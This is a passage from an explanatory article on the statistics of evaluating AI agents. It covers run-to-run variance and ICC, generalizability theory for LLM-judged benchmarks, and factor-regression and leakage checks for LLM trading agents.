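Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of half the tasks and a 10% chance of passing each of the rest. Its average is 50%, and each task's pass rate is 0.4 away from that, so the variance between tasks is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance between runs of one task is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The ICC is the variance between tasks divided by the total variance, or 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. An agent with a 50% chance on every task has the same average but an ICC of 0.

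The ICC also shows how misleading it is to treat runs as independent. With T runs per task, the true variance of the average is larger than the simple formula suggests by a factor of

1 + (T − 1) × ICC

For the first agent and five runs per task, the factor is 3.56. On 89 tasks, the standard error of the agent's score is 4.5 points instead of 2.4. If we care only about performance on those 89 tasks, not on others like them, the choice of tasks adds no error and the standard error is 1.4 points. Snorkel AI describes the margins on the version 4.0 leaderboard as reflecting variation between runs, so they apply only to performance on the tasks tested.

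Mustahsan and colleagues calculated ICCs for agents on GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The table gives some of their results for models with web search, run 64 times per question. The last column is calculated from the published ICCs and between-question variances.

| | Accuracy | ICC | Variance between runs |
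|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hardest GAIA questions | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5, hardest GAIA questions | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.09 |

GPT-5's answers to the hardest GAIA questions varied about twice as much from run to run as GPT-4o's. The paper still concludes from the GAIA figures that GPT-5 is both more capable and more consistent, because it treats a higher ICC as a sign of consistency. GPT-4o's ICC was low because it failed nearly all of these questions, which left little variance between them.

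For the same reason, the paper is wrong to advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. If the agent in the example improved to a 90% chance on every task, its accuracy would rise from 50% to 90% and its ICC would fall from 0.64 to 0, while the variance between runs would stay at 0.09. The variance between runs is a more direct measure of an agent's consistency. Some of that variance may not come from the agent, since the researchers counted timeouts as wrong answers and used a language model as the grader.

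Their ICC estimates are also too high when there are few runs per question. They estimate σ_b² from the variance of the questions' average scores, but those averages still contain some luck, so the variance is σ_b² + σ_w²/T. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimated ICC was 0.43 with two runs per question, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Subtracting σ_w²/T from the variance corrects the bias.

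### When configurations are the groups

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, instead put the variance between configurations of an agent in the numerator. They gave agents four scientific tasks that had published specialist models, such as using images to estimate how far away galaxies are. They varied how much information the agent received, how it reasoned, how firmly the prompt told it to check its work, how long it had, and which model it used. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on every task.

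On the three tasks where the specialist model was better than the agent's own, differences between configurations accounted for 39.4% of the variance in scores among completed runs. The figure rose to 46.1% when the researchers excluded runs that scored little better than a trivial answer. This share of variance is an ICC, and it is a reliability in the sense of the first section because the researchers wanted to compare configurations. The ICC of Mustahsan and colleagues measures how well one run separates hard questions from easy ones, not how well a benchmark separates agents. The 0.46 for these configurations is therefore not comparable with the 0.63 for GPT-5 on the hardest GAIA questions.

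Averaging k runs raises the reliability to

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.461, five runs give a reliability of 0.81 and ten give 0.90. Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs for comparing configurations, though they warn that the average score of any one configuration remains uncertain.

These ICCs leave out runs that never finished, because they had no score. Across the four tasks, 42% of task-configuration combinations finished in some runs but not others. For a user who needs the task completed, that inconsistency may matter more than variation in the quality of finished work.

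The effect of a time limit also depended on the agent. Raising it from 5 to 20 minutes made the small and medium-sized models finish more often but lowered their average scores, while the largest model finished more often and scored higher. The pattern largely held among configurations that finished under every limit, so weaker runs now reaching the end don't fully explain it. The researchers suggest that a less capable model may spend the extra time on an approach that isn't working. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a short limit by adding the same number of points to every agent's score.

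## Benchmarks graded by language models: dividing the variance among questions, judges and runs

Automatic tests can't grade open-ended tasks, such as writing a letter of apology, the way they can check whether an agent repaired a program. Many benchmarks therefore have a second language model act as a judge and rate each answer. The judge adds a source of error that Terminal-Bench's automatic tests don't have, because a different judge might rate a different system higher.

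Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to separate all the sources of variance in ratings at once. Evaluators can use it to predict how precise a benchmark would be with more questions, more judges or repeated ratings. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applied the theory to 350,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. Nine language models judged 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) and rated every answer three times. The questions came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, which are benchmarks of open-ended requests, and from a fourth set that Anand assembled from questions on which systems' ratings differed widely.

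### The parts of a rating

The theory treats each rating as a sum of effects:

rating = overall average + system + question + judge + (system × question) + (system × judge) + (question × judge) + (system × question × judge) + run

The system effect is what the benchmark is meant to measure. The question effect is how easy the question is, and the judge effect is how lenient the judge is. A run here is one rating of an answer, so the run effect is the chance variation when the same judge rates the same answer again. Each system answered each question only once, so chance variation in a system's answers is included in the system × question effect.

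The terms with a × are interactions. Suppose two judges give two systems these average ratings:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| System B | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.55 |

Judge 1 is half a point more lenient, but this helps both systems equally. The judges also disagree about which system is better, since Judge 1 rates A 0.4 higher than B and Judge 2 rates B 0.2 higher than A. From the averages alone, we would expect Judge 1 to give A 3.55 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 3.85. The actual rating is 0.15 higher, and this difference is the system × judge interaction.

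Each effect has its own variance, called a variance component.

### Estimating the components

The first requirement is a crossed design, in which every judge rates every system's answer to every question. If Judge 1 had rated only System A and Judge 2 only System B, A would have led by 4.0 to 3.4, and it would have been impossible to tell how much of the gap came from the judges.

A single judge isn't enough either. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) calculated a common reliability statistic for a judge that got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. It was 0.52, the same as for an error-free answer key, because the statistic depended mostly on the test's questions and answers.

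The design also needs at least two runs per cell, meaning that each judge rates each answer at least twice. With only one run, the run effect can't be separated from the three-way interaction. Their sum is enough to plan a benchmark with single ratings, but not to predict whether repeated ratings would help. The judge must also generate a new response for each repeat. Anand first sent the requests through a service that stored earlier responses, and 99.8% of the repeats came back as exact copies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

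The next step is to calculate a mean square for each effect. This measures how much the averages for that effect vary, scaled so that if run-to-run chance were the only source of variance, every mean square would be about the same size. With n_q questions and n_r runs, the expected values are:

run: σ_e²

system × question × judge: σ_e² + n_r σ_sqj²

system × judge: σ_e² + n_r σ_sqj² + n_r n_q σ_sj²

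Here σ_e² is the variance between runs, and the letters s, q and j stand for system, question and judge. Each line contains the one above it plus one new component, so subtraction isolates the component:

σ_sj² = (mean square for system × judge − mean square for system × question × judge) / (n_r n_q)

With 30 questions, three runs and mean squares of 4.3 and 0.7, σ_sj² is (4.3 − 0.7)/(30 × 3), or 0.04. The other components come from similar subtractions. When a component's true value is close to zero, chance can make its estimate negative, and evaluators usually report negative estimates as zero.

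### Why more questions can't settle a disagreement between judges

Suppose the same judges rate two systems on the same questions. The question, judge and question × judge effects are then identical in both systems' averages, so they cancel when we subtract one average from the other. The remaining error variance in each system's average is

σ_sq²/n_q + σ_sj²/n_j + σ_sqj²/(n_q n_j) + σ_e²/(n_q n_j n_r)

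where n_j is the number of judges. Each component is divided by the number of separate draws of that effect. A new question brings a new system × question effect, so these effects average out as questions are added. But the same judge still rates the answers, with the same general preference for one system, so σ_sj² is divided only by the number of judges. With one judge and unlimited questions, the error variance falls to σ_sj² and stays there. The reliability of the scores therefore cannot exceed

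σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest gap between two systems' averages that would be significant at the 5% level:

1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The 2 is there because both averages contain error. In an invented example on a 0–5 scale, the variance components are 0.30 for system × question, 0.04 for system × judge, 0.20 for the three-way interaction and 0.10 for runs. With 30 questions, one judge and one run, the error variance is 0.30/30 + 0.04 + 0.20/30 + 0.10/30 = 0.06, and the minimum detectable difference is 0.68.

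| Questions | Judges | Runs | Ratings per system | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 1 | 10 | 300 | 0.66 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 300 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 10 | 1 | 300 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 6 | 1 | 300 | 0.32 |

The system × judge component is the smallest of the four, yet it causes two thirds of the error in the first row. Repeating every rating ten times hardly reduces that error. Adding a judge reduces the run-to-run noise as much as adding a run does, and also reduces the two terms for disagreement between judges, so extra runs make sense only when no more judges are available. For a fixed number of ratings, the error is lowest when the ratio of questions to judges is about σ_sq²/σ_sj². Here that is 7.5 to 1, or roughly 47 questions and six judges.

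A true difference equal to the minimum detectable difference would reach significance only half the time. Miller gives a formula that also lets the evaluator choose the chance of detecting a real difference. For an 80% chance, the factor of 1.96 becomes 2.8, which makes every figure in the table 43% larger.

### What the ratings contained

These are the components for MT-Bench with all nine judges. The figures marked "about" are calculated from other results that Anand published.

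| Source | Variance | Share of the variance in single ratings |
|---|---|---|
| System | 0.044 | 4.5% |
| System × question | 0.286 | 29% |
| System × judge | about 0.03 | 3% |
| System × question × judge | 0.267 | 27% |
| Run | about 0.10 | 10% |
| Question, judge and question × judge | about 0.25 | 26% |

The variance in the last row cancels when two systems answer the same questions and are graded by the same judges. The system × judge interaction accounts for only 3% of the variance in single ratings, but with 30 questions and one judge it causes more than half of the error in a comparison. The minimum detectable difference is 0.63 points with 30 questions and 0.54 with the benchmark's full 80.

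The results depend heavily on which judges count. The panel of nine included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one, and a second copy of one of the others. Anand treats the six current models as the main panel:

| | Highest possible reliability with one judge: nine-judge panel | Six-judge panel | Judges needed for a reliability of 0.8: nine-judge panel | Six-judge panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
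| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

With current judges, only MT-Bench falls below the conventional threshold of 0.8, and even that is uncertain because its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87.

The requirement of 25 judges also assumes only 30 questions. By the components above, about six judges would be enough with 60 questions. Anand advises evaluators to add judges before adding questions, but the study's best designs for MT-Bench add both as the number of ratings per system grows: 30 questions and four judges for 120 ratings, 60 and six for 360, and 108 and ten for 1,080. All use a single run.

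Anand then collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers. The median was 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale, and all 17 were below the minimum detectable difference of 0.54. This comparison is harsh because the 0.54 comes from the nine-judge panel and a formula that assumes two unrelated systems. Papers about new methods often compare a model with a modified version of itself. Both versions probably score well with the same judges and on the same questions, so more of the error would cancel.

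A paper can also limit its claim to the judge it used, in which case disagreement with other judges doesn't count as error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated ratings from three models and reports a reliability of 0.93 if the three stand for capable models in general, and 0.98 if the claim is only about those three. But readers usually take a benchmark score to mean more than that one particular model rated the answers highly.

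### Asking which answer is better

Changing the judges' instructions can improve reliability as much as adding judges. Anand's main study used a general-purpose scoring guide, while MT-Bench's instructions use a scale from 1 to 10 and supply reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On matched questions, systems and judges, switching to MT-Bench's instructions raised the highest possible reliability with one judge from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to three.

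Asking judges which of two answers is better raised it to 0.986 in a smaller test with 11 systems and four judges. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can balance this effect by showing each pair in both orders.

One judge is enough to rank systems as different as the ones in the test, whose win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, but not to separate similar systems, so Anand's conclusion that one judge is enough for this kind of comparison is too broad. The system × judge variance was 0.0011, so even with unlimited questions, a comparison with one judge could not detect a gap of less than about 9 percentage points. The median improvement in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand found was 7 points. Adding a second judge lowers the minimum detectable difference on 500 questions from 10.1 points to 7.5.

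### Why other studies report different shares

Other studies attribute very different shares of the variance to judges and runs. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer MT-Bench's questions and judge one another. They report that judge offsets, the differences between each judge's average and the panel's, account for more than 94% of benchmark variance at the default setting. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports that 44.7% of score variance comes from differences among scores for the same question. Messing analysed 141 answers from AILuminate, a test of whether chatbots give unsafe answers, and attributes 43.8% of the variance to judges.

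| Study | Whose variance it divides | Design | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand | Single ratings of many systems | 42 systems, nine judges, three runs | 4.5% from systems |
| Zhu and colleagues | One system's average over 80 questions | Five judges, with one rating per question | More than 94% from judges |
| Messing | The average safety rating of 141 answers | Three judges, several prompts and runs | 43.8% from judges |
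| Yagubyan | Single ratings of fixed answers | 29 questions, two judges, 50 runs | 44.7% within questions |

The judges' share is as high as 94% because Zhu and colleagues divided the variance of an average rating. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variance was 0.634 between questions and 0.339 between judges. Averaging over 80 questions reduces the variance between questions to 0.008, but with one judge, the variance between judges stays at 0.339. In single ratings, judges account for only 18% to 29% of the variance, depending on the system.

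Messing also studied an average, but with three judges, which reduces the judges' share of the variance. That analysis treats each answer as a separate item, so the variance between items includes differences between the four chatbots, and the method cannot show whether the judges favoured different chatbots. Judge effects disappear when a test has an answer key. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Messing found that differences between questions in the same category accounted for 72.2% of the variance. Judges also tend to agree more when there is a right answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check whether answers to questions were accurate, and the models were right 96.5% of the time on average.

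The answers in Yagubyan's study were all good, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so their quality varied little and chance made up a large share of the variance in ratings. The variance within questions was only 0.36, a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yagubyan attributes all of this variance to randomness in the judges, but the share due to randomness is 42% for one judge and 23% for the other, according to the paper's reliability figures. The pooled figure of 44.7% is higher than both, so it probably includes differences between the two judges or between the two answers to each question.

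Yagubyan recommends at least ten repeated ratings, while Anand's best designs use one. Repeats help when you need a dependable verdict on one answer. A majority vote needed 11 ratings to match the verdict from 50 ratings 95% of the time. A single rating suits a benchmark average, because the same noise shrinks with every added question. Messing found that three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error of the AILuminate average by 49% at nine times the cost, while five prompts and eight runs would cut it only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

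### When a judge's leniency cancels

A judge's general leniency cancels out when the same judge rates both systems on the same questions. In the ratings that Zhu and colleagues published, one judge gave Gemini 3 Flash an average of 8.02 out of 10 and another gave it 9.88. The gap between Gemini and GPT-5.2 varied much less, from 0.47 in GPT's favour to 0.19 in Gemini's. Across all five systems, general leniency made up about 61% of the variance in the judges' offsets, and only this part cancels out. The other 39% was disagreement about particular systems, which was enough that a randomly chosen judge picked a different winner than the full panel did about half the time, no matter how many ratings it gave.

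Judges seem to favour their own answers, but Anand attributes less than 5% of the system × judge variance to this self-preference. The only judge that put GPT-5.2 ahead was GPT-5.2 itself. In a medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Judges can also disagree widely without self-preference. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rated Qwen3-235B at least 13 points above the consensus, and GPT-OSS-120b rated it at least 10 points below.

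A judge's leniency doesn't cancel out when different judges rate the two systems. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) found that weaker judges tended to give higher scores, and advises against mixing judges in one leaderboard. The same problem arises when evaluators replace a benchmark's judge with a newer model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends trying the new judge on a saved set of answers first. If all the scores shift together, evaluators can adjust for the change, but if their ranking changes, they have to rate the old answers again.

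A judge's leniency also matters when a system has to reach a fixed pass mark, because it doesn't cancel out as it does when one system's score is subtracted from another's. The error variance then includes the judge component divided by the number of judges. In Kishore's simulated data, counting differences in severity between models and between prompts as error lowers the reliability of a single rating from 0.74 to 0.67.

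Zhu and colleagues propose rotating several judges through the questions so that each rates an equal share. Each answer still needs only one rating, and the judges' average offsets from the panel cancel, including their offsets for particular systems. This works only if the same judge rates every system's answer to a given question. With five ratings per question, rotation gave a different winner from the full panel 20% of the time, compared with 51% for a single judge. In the invented example, rotating six judges through 300 questions would lower the minimum detectable difference to 0.26, from 0.32 when all six rate the same 50 questions, but the systems would have to produce six times as many answers.

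Anand found that open-weight judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so a panel from one developer would understate how much judges disagree.

A panel cannot cancel a preference that all its judges share, because under the theory, a shared preference counts as a real difference between systems. In Anand's study, answer length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks. On news summaries that human experts had also rated, moving from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with the experts only from 0.60 to 0.71.

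## Trading agents: rising markets mistaken for skill

The trading agents in this section are programs that give a language model prices and news and prompt it to choose what to buy and sell. Their score is the money they make or lose, so they don't need a judge. Profit alone isn't evidence of skill in a rising market, because almost any collection of stocks makes money, whoever chose it.

Developers of many trading agents report beating the market. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) surveys systems with claimed returns from 23% to over 400%. One system, TradingAgents, had a Sharpe ratio between 5.6 and 8.2. This ratio is the return above what cash would earn, divided by how much the return fluctuates. The US stock market's long-run ratio is below 1. But the TradingAgents test covered only Apple, Google and Amazon shares from January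 to March 2024, when all three rallied.

Nguyen and Pham checked eight systems against five requirements, such as subtracting trading costs and testing in both rising and falling markets, and none met more than two. Trading costs alone can erase a large profit. An agent that buys and sells daily and pays 0.1% to 0.2% each time loses 25 to 50 percentage points of return a year.

Live contests avoid some of these problems. In the first season of Alpha Arena, which ended on 3 November 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances as $12,231 for Qwen3 Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, and between $4,126 and $5,799 for the other four. The contest lasted just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Qwen's 22% gain is the best of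 six short runs, so the winner's curse applies. Nof1, the lab that organised the contest, warned in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that early successes "may be the result of luck" and promised more statistical rigor in later seasons.

### Alpha and exposure

Financial economists separate stock-picking from market gains with a factor regression. A factor is a broad source of return that anyone can buy cheaply, such as the whole stock market. The regression takes the agent's return on each day and fits

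agent's return − cash return = α + β₁ × factor 1 + β₂ × factor 2 + … + noise

Each β (beta) is an exposure. If an agent tends to gain 0.6% when the market beats cash by 1%, its market beta is 0.6. Alpha is the average return that the exposures don't explain.

Suppose an agent gains 12% in a year when cash earns 4%, the stock market earns 14%, and growth stocks beat the market by 5 points. The agent has a beta of 0.6 to the market and 0.2 to growth stocks.

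| Source | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | | 4% |
| Market | 0.6 × 10% | 6% |
| Growth stocks | 0.2 × 5% | 1% |
| Total without any stock-picking | | 11% |
| Alpha | 12% − 11% | 1% |

A mixture of cash and index funds with the same exposures would have earned 11%, so only one point of the agent's return can be attributed to its choices. The agent had a positive alpha even though it trailed the market by 2 points. Another agent might borrow money to reach a market beta of 1.3 and earn 4% + 1.3 × 10% = 17%. It would beat the market by 3 points with an alpha of zero.

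An estimated alpha still contains luck, because the regression removes only the luck that came from the factors' returns. If a company whose shares the agent held happened to receive a takeover bid, the resulting gain counts as alpha.

### Six models in three markets

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, November 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind, a backtest that simulated trading on past data. Six small and mid-sized models from four companies traded 56 large US stocks in three periods: the rising market of January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Each agent started with $100,000, could hold up to ten stocks, and made decisions after every fifth trading day. Orders went through at the next morning's opening price, with trading costs included.

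The table gives average returns from the runs that hid company names and dates.

| | Runs per period | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
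| S&P 500 index fund | | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| All 56 stocks equally | | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

All six models kept about half their money in cash, which helped when stocks fell and hurt when stocks rose. Anyone who saw only the 2022 column would wrongly conclude that all six could beat the market.

Wang's regression used four factors: the market, small companies, growth stocks and recent winners. None of the 91 runs, including those that showed real names, had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, exposure made up 78% of the return, counting gains and losses by their absolute size. For the agent in the example, that share would be 7 of the 8 points above cash, or 88%.

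Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 points apart on average. If single runs vary that much by luck, six equally good models with these numbers of runs would typically finish about 9 points apart. The best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so the 2026 column is no evidence that any of the models trades better than another.

The trend-following rule, which buys stocks whose recent average price has risen above their longer-run average, made more than every model in 2026 and 2020. This comparison slightly overstates how good the rule is, because it was the most profitable of five rules that Wang tried. Another of the five lost 6.5% in 2026 and 15.1% in 2022.

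The 2020 column also shows how much the choice of list matters. Wang chose the 56 stocks from today's largest companies, which are large partly because their shares have done well since 2020. Holding all of them would have beaten the index by 23 points. This survivorship bias raises the return of anyone who picks from the list.

### Compared with a random stock

A year-long run produces only one return but many decisions, and Wang scored each decision separately. For every purchase or sale, Wang replaced the stock with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. If an agent buys a bank stock that gains 3% over the next week, and random financial stocks also gain 3%, the purchase shows no skill.

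An agent that picks at random should land at the 50th percentile of these substitutes on average. The runs averaged the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, compared with the four to five expected at each end by chance. Wang also replaced every holding in each portfolio with a random stock, keeping the amounts invested the same. The agents' returns averaged the 48th percentile when the replacements came from the same sectors, and the 55th when they came from any sector. The second figure may reflect some ability to choose sectors, but the effect is small.

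Comparing decisions with random stocks also removes the survivorship bias. Nearly every stock on the list was outperforming the index, so agents could pick stocks that beat it without skill. Twenty trading days after a purchase, the stocks that agents bought had beaten the index by a statistically significant 1.01% on average, but the stocks they sold had also beaten it, by 0.94%.

All five models that traded regularly consistently preferred stocks with good news, as measured by a score in the prompt. This score was almost uncorrelated (0.004) with how the stocks did against the index over the next five days. When Wang removed the news from the prompts of two models, their returns changed by −0.3 points (interval −3.4 to +2.7). Giving each stock another company's headlines made no clear difference either.

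### News from the future

A backtest can also make an agent look skilled by leaking information that no trader had at the time. The New York stock market closes at 16:00, and companies often publish their results a few minutes later. If the software matches news to prices by date alone, a headline from 16:05 appears next to that day's closing price, and the agent can buy before the price has reacted.

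Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that uses no language model. It buys a stock for one day after a headline reports better results than expected or a raised forecast, and bets against the stock after the opposite news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade in 2026 when headlines were matched by date, but lost 6.7 basis points with the correct publication times and trades at the next opening price.

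All of the apparent profit came from trades on 178 headlines published after the market closed. With the faulty dates, those trades earned 103 basis points each, while the remaining trades lost about 16 each. With the correct times, trades on the same 178 headlines lost 8.3 basis points each.

Wang's benchmark therefore shows each headline only after its publication minute. To check for leaks, it replays a model's recorded answers in copies of the market where everything after a chosen day is random. If any prompt from before that day changes, future information must have reached it. The check caught all 48 leaks Wang planted when the chosen days were ones on which the agent traded. When the days were set at fixed points in the calendar, it missed every leak in the one-day 2026 runs.

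### What the models remember of 2022

Correct timestamps don't help if the model's training data covered the period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements and got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also showed strong recall of 2022, with a correlation of 0.52, while the small Llama model showed almost none.

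This could have ruined the 2022 test, so Wang ran it both with real names and with names and dates disguised. Surprisingly, GPT-5.6 Luna did worse with real names, losing an average of 9.7% in 2022 compared with 3.7% when they were disguised, because it held more stock in a falling market. Real names didn't improve its forecasts of individual stocks. The model seems not to use these memories when it trades, though a different prompt might bring them out. Disguising the names is still a sensible precaution, and so is asking the model directly what it remembers.

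### Twenty years instead of six months

Another way to test a claim is to use a longer period. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) built FINSABER, a backtest that covers 2004 to 2024 and was first released in 2025. Each year it chooses stocks from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including ones that later failed. They used it to test two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, which decide when to buy and sell a given stock.

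When five stocks were chosen at random each year, holding them returned 6.7% annually, while trading them returned 4.5% for FinAgent and lost 0.1% for FinMem. When the stocks were recent winners, FinAgent beat holding, 14.0% to 9.9%. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha in the tests that measured it, even though the models' training data probably covered much of this period, which should have helped them.

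Li and colleagues also divided the years into market regimes, calling a year "bull" if the S&P 500 rose at least 20% and "bear" if it fell at least 20%.

| Average Sharpe ratio | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the stocks | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

They conclude that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The claim about rising markets is better supported, because the sample has only one bear year by their definition, 2008. The index fell slightly less than 20% in 2022, so that year doesn't count.

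FinMem's result on Microsoft shares has become a standard example of a claim that collapsed. Its developers reported a gain of 23.3% over six months, and Nguyen and Pham write that this became a loss of 22% "under controlled re-evaluation". The figures in FINSABER's paper show something less tidy:

| Test of FinMem on Microsoft | Period | FinMem | Microsoft shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' report | October 2022 to 10 April 2023 | +23.3% | +21.2% |
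| Rerun with GPT-4o | the same | +12.8% | +21.2% |
| Rerun with GPT-4o-mini | the same | −7.1% | +21.2% |
| Result from a rival agent's paper | October 2022 to 10 June 2023 | −22.0% | +32.6% |

The 22% loss covers two more months than the original test, and Li and colleagues copied it from the paper that introduced FinCon, a competing agent. Their own reruns over the original period gave a smaller gain with one model and a modest loss with the other. The reruns are better evidence against the original claim because they cover the same period. Even the gain originally reported was only 2 percentage points more than the shares themselves earned.

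### Reports of real profits

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion, that language-model agents "consistently outperform simple buy & hold strategies". Its benchmark was live, so future information couldn't leak. Four agent designs, each run with five language models, made daily decisions on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025.

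The paper's own results don't support this. There were 20 combinations of design and model:

| | Buying and holding | Best combination | Combinations that beat holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | +40.8% | 0 of 20 |
| Ethereum | +18.6% | +39.7% | 5 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | +5.0% | 2 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | +23.7% | 16 of 20 |

Most of the successes came from BioMarin, the only one of the four assets that fell, where an agent could succeed just by staying out of the market. The five successes on Ethereum all came from one design, HedgeFundAgent, which had exactly the same return with every language model, so they are effectively one result.

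In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters, said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio. Such a portfolio balances bets on some stocks with bets against others so that its market beta is about zero. A rising market can't explain the gain, though exposure to other factors could. The article says the result could be luck. It doesn't give the length of the record or how much the returns varied, so an outsider can't calculate a standard error.

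Another founder told the same author that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If the account is accurate, luck is a poor explanation for this gain. Fair bets leave a gambler's expected wealth unchanged, so the chance of multiplying the stake by K is at most 1/K, or about 1 in 57,000 here. One person among that many might still succeed by luck, and people would hear only from that person, but the founder's company, Preseen, also does well in forecasting contests. The profit probably reflects skill at finding mispriced bets in small markets. The founder said that the AI had already taken most of the easy money there, so the method may not carry over to large US stocks.

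*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) is a trading company's study of its own agents. It covers 2,627 cryptocurrency trades by four agents between February and August 2026, 18% of which involved real orders. The average trade made 0.05% after fees. One agent with 178 trades earned all of the profit, and the other three together lost money. That agent bet on falling prices in 76% of its trades, and the market at one point dropped 29% during the period, so some of its profit may have come from the market's fall rather than skill. The researchers say their results do not prove a lasting edge.

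### How long a record has to be

The lack of significant alphas in Wang's benchmark is only weak evidence that the agents lack skill. With about a year of daily returns, the typical standard error of a run's alpha was 7.2 percentage points. An estimated alpha would have to be about 14% a year to be significant, which very few professional investors achieve.

Suppose an agent has a true alpha of 5% a year, which would be excellent. One year's data would show a significant result only about one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an evaluator would need

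(2.8 × 7.2 / 5)² ≈ 16 years

Nobody will run the same model for 16 years. Running it with more seeds over the same year helps only a little, because every run trades in the same market. If the model tends to buy technology stocks and they happen to do well that year, every run benefits.

The average alpha across all 91 runs is more informative, and its interval barely extends above zero. Wang calculated the interval by resampling the 18 combinations of model and period, which treats them as independent. But all six models traded in the same three markets, and most of them bought on the same good news, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The scores for the 9,101 individual decisions are the best evidence that these agents couldn't pick stocks, because they cover many days and companies and are less affected by this problem.

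The result also applies to only one kind of agent. Wang called each model once per decision, without tools or a long memory, and gave it only public information about the world's most closely watched companies. A stronger model that can do its own research, or one that trades in small companies whose prices react more slowly, might do better.

### Choosing how much to hold

Factor regression does not count exposure as skill. But the agent decides how much stock to hold, and that decision counts as the agent's own under the test of control in the first section. An agent that sold everything before a crash and bought it back at the bottom would deserve credit, even if it only ever traded an index fund.

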